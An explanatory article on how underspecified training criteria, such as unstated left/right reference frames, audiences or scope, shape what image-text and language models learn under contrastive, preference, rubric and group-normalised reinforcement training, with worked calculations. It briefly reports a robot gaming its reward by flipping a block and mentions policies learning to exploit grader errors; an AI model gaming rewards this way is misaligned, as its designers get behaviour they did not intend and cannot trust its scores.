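# Training AI models against ambiguous specifications

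## How a training criterion can leave its meaning open

A specification for an AI model is everything that states what the model should do: instructions, criteria, labels, tests and the guidelines that human graders follow. During training, a human or automatic grader checks outputs against a criterion, which is a single condition such as "the caption is true of the picture". Training penalizes outputs that fail, making them less likely. This assumes that each output either meets the criterion or fails it. Sometimes an output does neither, because whether it meets the criterion depends on something nobody wrote down.

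A model might write the caption "The bag is left of the man" for a photograph of a man facing the camera, with a bag on the left of the picture. The caption is true from the viewer's perspective but false from the man's, since the bag is on his right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar scene in *Allocentric Perceiver* to explain why image-language models struggle with viewpoint, and add that training datasets rarely distinguish the two perspectives.

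A criterion has the form P(output, frame), where the frame is the unstated viewpoint, audience, convention or range that the criterion needs before it is true or false. For the bag, P(caption, viewer) is true and P(caption, man) is false. The specification supplies only P(output), but a grader still has to return a verdict. The grader therefore supplies a frame, often without noticing, and the model receives the value of P(output, grader's frame). *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows for a missing frame in its notation, where each test case combines a scene, a spatial relation, a language and a frame that can be empty.

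An admissible reading is an interpretation of a criterion that a competent speaker could reasonably intend in the context. The viewer's left and the man's left are both admissible readings, but the left of a passer-by outside the picture is not. A conflict case is an item on which two admissible readings give opposite verdicts. The photograph is a conflict case, but it would not be if the man had his back to the camera, because his left and the viewer's left would then coincide. A target is underspecified when the available information does not settle which admissible reading is meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a version of this idea in its training examples, which list one correct answer for a clear request and several for an ambiguous one.

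"Underspecified" has another established use in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a training pipeline that can return many different predictors, all equally good on held-out data. This can happen even when every label is beyond dispute, whereas this section is about criteria that leave the correct label open.

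### Three spatial frames

Space is the best-studied case. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, distinguishes three coordinate systems that languages use to locate one thing relative to another on the horizontal plane.

The relative frame needs an object, a landmark and a viewpoint. "The ball is left of the tree" works this way, since a tree has no left side of its own. *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space* gives the example of someone who is told that the glass on the left holds wine and the glass on the right holds poison, and who needs to know where the speaker was standing to tell which is safe. The intrinsic frame needs only the object and the landmark, because the direction comes from the landmark's own parts. The front of a television is the side people watch, and the front of a car is the side that normally leads when it moves. The absolute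 frame uses fixed bearings such as north. English speakers use it mostly for geography, but speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use it at every scale. Majid, Bowerman and colleagues report in *Can language restructure cognition?* that they would speak of an ant on someone's "south leg".

Levinson separates the frames by what happens to a true description when something rotates:

| Frame | Example | Still true if the viewer moves round? | Still true if the landmark turns? | Still true if the whole scene turns? |
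|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | ball to the left of the chair | no | yes | no |
| Intrinsic | ball at the chair's front | yes | no | yes |
| Absolute | ball north of the chair | yes | yes | no |

Languages with a relative frame of reference tend to have an intrinsic one that uses some of the same terms, which Levinson thinks more or less guarantees that "left", "right", "front" and "back" are ambiguous. Grammar can sometimes show which frame is meant, as in "to the left of the chair" versus "at the chair's left", but often it does not.

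Lee and colleagues describe the speaker's own viewpoint as the preferred one in English when nobody names a frame of reference. But other readings are still admissible, and the preference weakens for objects with an obvious front. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) discusses a prompt that asks a model to mark the empty space to the right of a chair. People readily interpret "right" from the viewpoint of someone sitting in the chair, which puts the correct points in an entirely different region of the image than the speaker's viewpoint does.

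The word "relative" leaves some ambiguity too. The viewpoint may belong to the speaker, the listener or a third person. Languages also differ in how they project a viewer's front and back onto a landmark that has neither. In English, "The cat is in front of the tree" means that the cat is between the speaker and the tree, while the corresponding Hausa sentence means that it is on the far side of the tree.

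Research on image-language models mostly uses two coarser terms, "egocentric" for the viewer's frame and "allocentric" for the others. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) calls the problem "reference-frame ambiguity". Current models handle the viewer's frame reasonably well but do much worse with the subject's frame, according to *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026).

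### Audience and scope

Besides a viewpoint, the missing argument can be cultural background or time. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to ask for missing context in questions about images, also has categories for both. Two other kinds of missing argument matter a great deal for language models.

Judgments of tone depend on the audience. Suppose the criterion is "the email is polite" and the model writes "Hi Sam, quick nudge on that invoice." This is polite enough between colleagues who write to each other daily, but curt as a first letter to an elderly client. A grader who has only the email and the word "polite" must imagine a recipient, and two careful graders may imagine different ones.

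An instruction often leaves its scope open. For example, a programmer who has been discussing one function in a long file might type "remove the comments." That could mean the comments in the function or all of them in the file. If the model removes only the function's comments, it may leave most of the job undone. If it removes every comment in the file, it may delete documentation that the programmer never asked it to remove.

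### Vagueness, noise and misspecification

Several other faults produce disputed or unwanted verdicts, and they need different repairs.

A vague criterion has borderline cases even after someone fixes the frame of reference. If "left" means the viewer's left, a ball directly to the left of the tree is a clear case, but a ball mostly behind the tree and slightly to the left is not. Lee and colleagues draw on psychological work on "regions of acceptability" around each direction, and their scoring accepts the full half-circle centred on it. A threshold like this, or a graded score in place of a yes or no, is the right sort of remedy for vagueness, whereas specifying the viewpoint again would not help. Graders' criteria can be vague too. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against conditions like "overall natural and fluent" unless the writer can turn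 them into concrete properties.

Label noise means wrong verdicts on items that have a right answer. For example, an annotator who knows that the viewer's frame applies and sees the bag on the left but clicks "right" has produced noise. More annotators help because independent mistakes tend to cancel in a majority vote. In a frame conflict, however, a majority vote selects the more popular frame, and every correct answer given in the other frame is recorded in the dataset as an error.

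Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, make a related distinction for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trace disagreement between annotators to ambiguity in the sentences, gaps in the guidelines, or the annotators' own behaviour. In one of their examples, a person is halfway to the subway before deciding to walk to work, and the label depends on which moment the second sentence describes. A clearer instruction would resolve that disagreement, but it would not correct an annotator who marks two sentences as equivalent because they share most of their words. Labels alone do not show which cause produced a disagreement, and Jayaweera and Dorr knew of no established method for separating the causes.

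A misspecified target has a definite meaning that differs from what its designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The measurement was unambiguous, so the designers had to choose a different target rather than clarify the existing one.

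Whether a target is misspecified or underspecified depends on context. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A criterion that takes the request at face value rewards lists of beginner's vocabulary. That might be an admissible reading if the user hadn't mentioned the article, but the fluent summary makes it wrong, so the grader has the wrong target.

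### From criterion to penalty

How a verdict reaches the model depends on the kind of training. Four kinds matter here.

Contrastive training teaches a model to match images with captions. The model gives every image-caption pair a similarity score s. For an image i with its own caption c, and leaving out a scaling constant, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^s(i,c) / Σ e^s(i,c′) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The loss falls as the true caption takes a larger share of the total. In ordinary batches the competing captions describe quite different pictures, so a model can do well while ignoring word order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) therefore adds hard negatives, slightly altered captions that training treats as wrong, such as one in which the horse and the zebra have changed places. Each image now competes against twice as many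 captions. The downward push on a wrong caption is proportional to the share it currently holds, so the altered captions that the model finds most plausible take the heaviest penalty. All this presupposes that the alteration made the caption false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, point out that it need not, since "holding" can become "grasping" with no change in what the picture must show. "The bag is right of the man" is a worse case, because it is true in the man's frame and enters training as a falsehood.

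In preference training, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score the model assigns to an answer and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The data include the annotator's choice but not the reason for it. If a prompt asks for an email to Sam without saying who Sam is, one annotator might imagine a colleague and another a client, and they could rank the same two emails in opposite orders.

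A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, whose results are combined into a score. Usually a judge, a language model that grades outputs against criteria, decides whether each criterion is met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines each criterion as a function from a prompt and a response to 0 or 1. This is almost exactly P(output), and it leaves out the frame unless the prompt or the criterion happens to contain it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the weights of the desired properties a response has and the undesired properties it lacks, then divides by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for answering the question, 2 for politeness and 1 for not repeating the question. An answer that satisfies everything except the judge's idea of politeness scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge had graded politeness for a different audience, the same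 answer would have scored 1.

Mehta and colleagues encountered this problem with a criterion that told a poem to avoid alliteration. The judge failed the phrase "his heart" because both words begin with the same letter, but "his" is unstressed, so the phrase is not alliteration in the poetic sense. They warn that ambiguous criteria make the judge a source of noise, but the errors may be systematic rather than random. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that work on rubric rewards treats the judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model. A single model may well choose the same reading each time, and its errors would then not average out.

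The last setting is reinforcement learning with a test. The model being trained, known as the policy, produces an answer, and a program returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *Autorubric* (2026) contrasts such programmatic checks with rubric rewards, which nobody can verify deterministically. But a test can give consistent results and still be based on an arbitrary reading of the instruction. For example, if the instruction is "remove the comments" and the test searches the whole file for comments, every answer is graded as if the instruction applied to the whole file, even though it doesn't specify that scope.

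Rubric scores and test results commonly pass through one more step, the group-normalised reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as part of an algorithm called GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and the algorithm rescales each reward by the mean and spread of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version, every token of the answer gets the same advantage, so the signal does not show which part failed.

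Suppose the policy writes eight answers to "remove the comments". Six clean the function and two clean the file, all without mistakes. If the test requires a clean file, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two passing answers get advantages of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If the test instead requires only a clean function, the signs flip for the same answers, and the six get +0.58 while the two get −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Prompts on which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail have a small standard deviation and so produce larger advantages. If only one of the eight answers happened to match the grader's interpretation, it would get +2.65.

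### The claim to test

The example suggests that whenever an answer is right on one admissible reading and wrong on another, the verdict shows which reading the grader used. It doesn't show whether the model saw the picture correctly or edited the code competently. The verdict reflects the quality of the answer only when all admissible readings agree.

The designer may want the model to learn the grader's reading. If every caption in a dataset uses the viewer's left, and users expect that, then penalising the man's left teaches a useful convention. This limits the thesis, but the penalty is useful there because somebody settled the reading, even if they never wrote it down. The thesis is strongest where graders disagree with each other, or where the reading is an accident of how someone built the test.

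People can learn a frame of reference just from being told whether their answers are correct, but they make errors along the way. Janzen, Haun and Levinson (2012), in *Tracking Down Abstract Linguistic Meaning*, showed Dutch speakers sentences such as "the ball is in front of the man", each followed by a picture, and asked whether the two matched. The instructions named no frame. The feedback followed the intrinsic frame in one half of the session and the relative frame in the other, with no warning of the switch. Participants made an average of 8.75 errors before the switch and 15.64 after it, though the task and the kinds of picture stayed the same.

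## What a penalty teaches when the reading is not fixed

In the experiment with Dutch speakers, the feedback changed frames once, halfway through the session, but in a training set it can change from one item to the next. What the AI model learns depends on how often graders use the intended reading and on when they switch. A simple model with two readings can quantify both. It is only an illustration, but published theorems about noisy graders and pooled preferences apply to it.

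### A grader with two readings

Suppose a criterion has two admissible readings and the designer intends one of them. A good answer meets the criterion on the intended reading. The grader uses the intended reading with probability q and the other reading otherwise, and applies either without error. A share c of the items are conflict cases.

On an ordinary item the readings agree, so the grader passes every good answer and fails every bad one. On a conflict case, a good answer passes only if the grader happens to use the intended reading, which has probability q. A bad answer passes if the grader uses the other reading, which has probability 1 − q. Youden's index J is the share of good answers that a grader passes minus the share of bad answers that it passes, so

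J on conflict cases = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

A perfect grader has a J of 1, a grader that passes good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that is always wrong has a J of −1. If conflict cases are as common among the good answers as among the bad ones, the grader passes 1 − c(1 − q) of all good answers and c(1 − q) of all bad ones. This gives

J overall = 1 − 2c(1 − q)

Now let c = 0.4 and q = 0.3, as might happen when the designer intends the man's left but most graders assume the viewer's. On the conflict cases, J is −0.4, so the grader passes bad answers more often than good ones. This is easy to miss because the grader passes 72% of good answers and 28% of bad ones overall, for a J of +0.44, which looks like an imperfect but usable signal.

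Average accuracy can hide this. If a model starts out right on half of each kind of item and ends up right on every ordinary item but wrong on every conflict case, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The grader's scores are even more misleading. That model passes 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), while a model that is right about everything passes only 72% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). A designer who keeps the version with the highest grader score would therefore keep the one that gets every conflict case wrong.

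### Learning forwards and backwards

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether training would push a model that way. It derives what reinforcement learning with group-normalised rewards does when the grader has a given J. For each prompt, it divides the policy's possible answers into good and bad, where p is the share that are bad. The grader gives each answer a 1 or 0.

The average reward m equals the pass rate of good answers minus J × p, since each replacement of a good answer by a bad one lowers the chance of a pass by J. A reward that is always 0 or 1 and has mean m has standard deviation σ = √(m(1 − m)). Subtracting m and dividing by σ gives the good answers an average advantage of Jp/σ and the bad ones −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is

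advantage gap = J / σ

The policy's update changes the log-odds of a bad answer in proportion to this gap and to p(1 − p), which is small when nearly all the answers are of one kind and there is little to compare. Converting log-odds back into a share brings in p(1 − p) a second time. With a learning rate η, the share of bad answers therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

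Everything on the right-hand side except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the bad share grows or shrinks. If J is above 0, the bad share shrinks towards 0. If J is 0, it changes only by random drift from sampling. If J is below 0, it grows towards 1.

In a conflict case from the example, with q = 0.3 and half the policy's answers bad, m and σ are both 0.5 and the gap is −0.8. The share of bad answers rises at a rate of 0.05η, so the policy unlearns the intended reading at 40% of the speed at which a perfect grader would teach it (0.125η).

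In the two-reading model, the boundary on conflict cases is at q = 0.5, regardless of the overall value of J. The ordinary items don't change this, even if the AI being trained interprets the word "left" the same way everywhere. It passes the ordinary items with either frame, so only the conflict cases affect which frame it learns.

Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that it slows learning but does not change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect grader. Solving their equation for q = 0.75, which gives that J on a conflict case, suggests that this estimate is about right early on but too low later. If half the answers are bad at the start, reducing that share to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect grader, and reducing it to 1% takes 4.9 times as long. With a perfect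 grader, σ shrinks as bad answers become rare, which enlarges the advantages and speeds up the end of training. An inconsistent grader still fails a quarter of the good answers, so σ stays large. In the long run, the share of bad answers falls as 1/t² if the grader never fails a good answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

The equation is a theorem about idealised training, with very small steps and fresh answers from the current policy, and it describes the average over random sampling. The policy must also produce both good and bad answers at the start, because a kind of answer that never occurs cannot emerge under the equation. The equation leaves out the KL penalty, which is often added to keep the policy close to a reference model. With that penalty, the bad share settles at an intermediate value, below the reference model's share if J is positive and above it if J is negative.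 Rad and colleagues also found the change of direction near J = 0 in coding experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards.

When a specification is ambiguous, the most fragile assumption is that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. For example, a grader might use the viewer's frame unless the caption contains the word "his". The policy could then learn to add or drop the word, which would change J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, found no comparable theory for errors that depend on the content of the response and that the policy can exploit.

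### Updates from equally good answers

Group normalisation can also produce updates when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good emails to Sam. If the grader makes the same assumptions about Sam each time, the emails all pass or all fail, so every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups contribute no gradient and that at least one training algorithm discards them.

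Now suppose that the grader pictures a colleague when reading four of the emails and an elderly client when reading the other four. Four emails pass and four fail. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the passing emails get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones get −1. The example is invented, but the arithmetic is general. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the formula for any group with n⁺ passes and n⁻ failures:

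advantage of a pass = √(n⁻/n⁺), advantage of a failure = −√(n⁺/n⁻)

Neither expression depends on the content of the answers. If the grader marked the same eight emails many times, choosing a recipient at random each time, each email's advantage would average to zero. But training updates the policy after each marking. If the four lucky emails all happen to mention the due date, the update makes the policy slightly more likely to mention due dates.

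Such splits are common. A grader who tosses a coin to choose between two recipients gives all eight emails the same mark less than 1% of the time. A grader who pictures the usual recipient 90% of the time still splits the group in 57% of cases. The most common split is then a single failure, which gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven emails get +0.38 each.

Dividing by the standard deviation is only part of the cause. Without it, the four-to-four group would still have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The division does more harm when scores are graded and nearly equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when one answer scores above an otherwise tied group, it gets the same advantage as a lone pass among failures, however small the difference. If seven emails score 0.80 on a rubric and the judge's inconsistent scoring of politeness raises the eighth to 0.81,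 that email gets the maximum advantage of +2.65. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved results when the reward came from a noisy learned model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

### When the grader picks a reading

So far q has described how often the grader uses the intended reading. When the grader chooses a reading also matters. It might choose once for the whole of training, once for each prompt, or once for each answer.

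| Grader picks a reading | Advantages on a conflict case | Eight equally good answers | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| once, before training | same direction every time | all zero | a convention, intended or not |
| for each prompt | whole group reverses when the reading changes | all zero | conflicting targets, with a lean towards the more common reading |
| for each answer | readings mixed within the group | usually not zero | the same lean, buried in noise |

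A grader with one fixed reading isn't noisy, so q can only represent the designer's uncertainty, before training, about which reading the grader will use. If the grader uses the intended reading, J on conflict cases is +1 and the policy learns a useful convention. Otherwise, J is −1 and the policy learns the wrong convention just as efficiently.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Among answers that are equally right or wrong, random errors do not depend on the question or the answer. Systematic errors do, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. They conclude from controlled experiments that the overall error rate does not determine the outcome. The two-reading model gives a simple example of why. A grader who always uses the wrong reading, on a dataset where 20% of items are conflict cases, has an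 overall J of 0.6. So does a grader who picks a reading at random when 40% of items are conflict cases. The first grader trains the policy towards the wrong reading on 20% of items, while the second favours neither reading on 40% of items.

Picking a reading for each prompt has a neater mathematical effect. In the earlier example of "remove the comments", changing the test reversed the sign of all eight advantages. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that this happens whenever every verdict in a group flips. If the verdicts flip with probability 1 − q, the average advantage is

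q × A + (1 − q) × (−A) = (2q − 1) × A

where A is the advantage under the intended reading. This is J on conflict cases again. At q = 0.6, the policy makes a fifth of the progress it would make with a consistent grader. But it still takes full-sized steps, about three forwards for every two back.

Ordinary grading errors would produce fewer reversals. Suppose one random event, with a probability of 40%, makes all the good answers in a group fail, and an independent event with the same probability makes all the bad ones pass. By Plesner and colleagues' formula, the group's advantages keep their direction 36% of the time and reverse 16% of the time. In the remaining 48%, every answer gets the same mark, so there is no update. The average is the same as before. A change of reading never cancels an update this way, because it fails the good answers and passes the bad ones at the same time.

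Some answers, however, are wrong under either reading. Suppose that four answers clean the function, two clean the file and two break the code. If the test requires a clean function, the function answers get +1 and the others −1. If it requires a clean file, the file answers get +1.73 and the others −0.58. When each test is equally likely, the average is +0.21 for cleaning the function, +0.37 for cleaning the file and −0.79 for breaking the code. The policy still learns not to break the code, because answers that do so fail under both readings.

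Plesner and colleagues assume that the grader makes a new choice each time training returns to a prompt. A stored dataset instead keeps one annotator's verdict permanently, so two similar photographs may have opposite labels throughout training. A large enough model could memorise each photograph's label, which would lower the training loss without teaching the model anything about new photographs.

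When the grader picks a reading for each answer, the average still has the same sign as 2q − 1, but the grader now also scores answers of equal quality differently, as in the four-to-four example. Plesner and colleagues point out that such noise can change the ranking within a group without reversing the whole set of advantages.

### Splitting or choosing

Even with a stable mixture of readings, different training objectives lead to different behaviour. Suppose q = 0.6 and the model must answer "left" or "right" on a conflict case. "Left" is correct under the intended reading, and the model answers "left" with probability s.

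Training on stored labels usually minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. Its average here is

−0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = 0.6. The model learns to reproduce the proportions in the data, so sampling from it gives "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40% of the time. A user who asks twice may get both.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward instead, which is

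0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

The average reward keeps rising until s = 1. Answering "left" every time earns 0.6, while a 60/40 split earns only 0.52. The minority reading disappears from the model's answers, even though two fifths of the verdicts supported it. If q had been 0.4, the intended reading would have disappeared instead.

A KL penalty softens this. Under the best policy, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the trained model answers "left" 88% of the time.

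A grader who accepts both readings can still train the policy to settle on whichever one it already favoured. Expected reward is the same however the policy divides its answers between the two readings, but Rad and colleagues show that their training dynamics are winner-take-all. Among equally good answers, the one that starts with the largest share eventually crowds out the others.

Preference training often combines both objectives, fitting a reward model with a log loss and then training the policy to maximise that reward. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove that if an annotator chooses between two answers in proportion to an underlying preference for each, the fitted reward equals the logarithm of that preference, up to a constant. With preferences of 60 and 40, the two rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4),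 or about 0.41, so the reward model still contains the split. Maximising the reward then removes it. Even with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, 60/40 becomes 98/2.

The proof requires all annotators to share a single set of preferences. Dumoulin and colleagues also simulated two people, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, and pooled their comparisons without recording who had made each one. The trained model served lukewarm coffee, which neither person liked. They then repeated the test with language models, using one simulated annotator that preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens and another that preferred 30 to 50. The trained model often wrote sentences of medium length. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

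When annotators disagree about tone, a model trained on their pooled labels can learn a compromise that none of them asked for, such as an email partway between brisk and formal. A choice between "left" and "right" has no such middle option.

### Preference labels as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe exactly how preference training combines such labels. They call anything that affects an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model "hidden context". An unstated frame fits this definition, and they give annotators who interpret the labelling instructions differently as an example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the annotator's type, the rubric and the situation as possible hidden contexts.

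Their main theorem is that standard preference training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer, across all the hidden contexts. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate.

When the loss is minimised, the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer equals its average win rate in the data, apart from a small correction for regularisation. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the answer that wins more often on average must get the higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a short version of the proof.

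Suppose that annotators compare three emails to Sam. Email A is brisk, B is plain and courteous, and C is formal. The designer has a colleague in mind, and 60% of the annotators imagine one too. They rank the emails A, B, C. The other 40% imagine an elderly client and rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, the average scores are

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
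- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins, although most annotators put A first. A would also beat each of the others 60 to 40 in a one-on-one vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the failure to choose Condorcet winners as one of the known faults that preference training inherits from Borda count.

Fitting the usual loss to these votes gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that annotators prefer B to A 58% of the time, but 60% of them prefer A. A policy that maximises this reward always writes B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) confirms that preference training without regularisation always chooses the answer with the highest Borda count.

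The example goes further than the J = 0 boundary. With two answers, the intended reading prevails as soon as more than half of the graders use it, but with three it can lose even when 60% of the annotators use it. The result also depends on C, an email that nobody thinks is best. If the annotators had never seen C, A would have won by 60 to 40.

The theorem assumes an ideal case in which annotators compare every pair equally often, data is unlimited, and the reward model can give any score to any answer. Real training uses a small sample of comparisons and one neural network for all prompts, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that both obscure the underlying rule. The three emails therefore illustrate a tendency and do not predict the outcome of any particular training run.

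Hidden context can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference training usually ranks answers by their average value, as a designer might want, if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. A change of frame doesn't meet this condition, because imagining a client both lowers the value of the brisk email and raises the value of the formal one.

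They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In the email example, suppose that annotators who imagine a colleague value A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, and those who imagine a client value them at 0, 2 and 1. On average A is worth 6 and B only 3.8, so preference training has picked the wrong email. Now suppose that the values are 3, 2 and 1 for a colleague, and −10, 3 and 2 for a client whom the brisk email would offend. A is then worth −2.2 on average and B is worth 2.4, so B is the right choice. Both sets of values produce the same rankings, so more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them.

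Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a real dataset of chatbot responses. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Reward models trained on these comparisons then scored pairs of responses to prompts designed to draw out harmful content. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels. A model trained on both sets of labels, without information about which criterion the annotators had used, scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time.

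## Left and right in image-text training

Most research on how image-text training handles left and right has used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one neural network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. The similarity score s(i,c) is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the caption's. The original CLIP barely distinguished left from right. *What's left can't be right* (Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque, 2023) found that captions of the form "X to the left of Y" and "X to the right of Y" had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for two random nouns. Given a photograph and both captions, CLIP chose the correct one 49% of the time. Larger CLIP models did no better on left and right. Across a series of models, accuracy at naming objects rose from 63% to 78%, but accuracy on left and right stayed at about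 50%.

One reason is that ordinary contrastive training rarely requires a model to tell left from right. Only about one in 500 captions in COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, contains the word "left" or "right". A model can also match "a tiger on the left side" to its image just by finding the tiger, unless the same batch has another tiger on the right. Training with hard negatives adds a competing caption and assumes it is false for the image.

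### One caption through training

Suppose a training set contains the photograph of a man facing the camera, with the caption "The bag is left of the man". A program changes "left" to "right", and training treats the result as false. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, describe two ways to use such a caption. NegCLIP, the model from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, adds the altered captions to the batch. Several later methods add a separate loss for each pair:

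loss = −log [ e^s(i,c) / (e^s(i,c) + e^s(i,c′)) ]

where c is the original caption and c′ the altered one, again leaving out a scaling constant. The downward push on the altered caption equals its share of the pair. CLIP starts out giving the two captions almost the same score, so that share is about 0.5. Once the original leads by 2, it has fallen to 0.12.

Nothing in this calculation depends on which way the man is facing, so training penalises "right" even though it is true in his frame. That teaches a convention as long as every caption uses the viewer's left. But suppose that someone captioned a similar photograph from the man's point of view. The original then contains "right", the program produces "left", and the push goes the other way. If a share q of the captions for such photographs use the viewer's frame, the average loss is lowest when the lead of "left" over "right" is

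lead = log [ q / (1 − q) ]

At q = 0.5 the best lead is zero, roughly where CLIP started. At q = 0.9 it is 2.2, and the updates at that lead balance only on average. Each caption in the viewer's frame pushes the lead up with a force of 0.1, and each caption in the man's frame pushes it down with a force of 0.9. If every caption used the same frame, the lead could keep growing.

Swapping the nouns to "The man is left of the bag" is safer here, because a plain bag has no left side of its own, so "left" can only mean the viewer's left. The swap doesn't help when both things have a front. If Ann and Ben face the camera, with Ann on the left of the picture, "Ann is left of Ben" is true from the viewer's position and "Ben is left of Ann" is true from Ann's.

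Some swaps leave a caption true in every frame, which creates label noise. Peleg and colleagues give the example of "In the top left corner", where swapping "top" and "left" doesn't change the meaning. The same is true of "dining" and "living" in "A dining room and living room". Peleg and colleagues avoid most of these cases by joining two unrelated images side by side and swapping a word from one image's caption with a word from the other's, so the result is true only by chance.

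### How people choose a frame

The size of q depends on which frame people use when nobody specifies one. For *Rel3D*, Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to arrange two objects in a virtual scene so that a relation such as "person to the left of car" held. As in Levinson's test, they then moved the viewer, showing each worker the finished scene from a different viewpoint and asking whether the relation still held. A yes meant the worker had used the car's own left, and a no meant the worker had used the viewer's.

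The choice of frame varied with both the object and the relation. Across objects, workers' choices for "to the left of" and "to the right of" had a correlation of 0.79, but their choices for "in front of" and "behind" had a correlation of only 0.4 and were very different for cameras. A dataset therefore has no single q, and assuming that every caption uses the viewer's frame would mislabel some objects more often than others.

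Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, collected captions for ordinary photographs. One photograph shows a potted plant that is to the left of a bench from the viewer's perspective but to the right from the bench's own perspective. They told annotators to mark a caption true if it was true from either perspective, so a caption placing the plant at the bench's left side and one placing it at the right side are both true. A program that made hard negatives by swapping "left" and "right" would label one of these true captions false.

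Liu and colleagues then found that, of 616 true captions about left and right, 84% used the viewer's frame, 11% used the landmark's, and 5% were true in both. The landmark's share was 16% in captions that mentioned a person and 9% in the others. If photographs like the one of the man and the bag followed the proportions for captions with people, q would be about 0.83 and the best lead about 1.6. The real q for conflict cases is probably lower, because some of the landmarks must have had no front, which left the viewer's frame as the only option.

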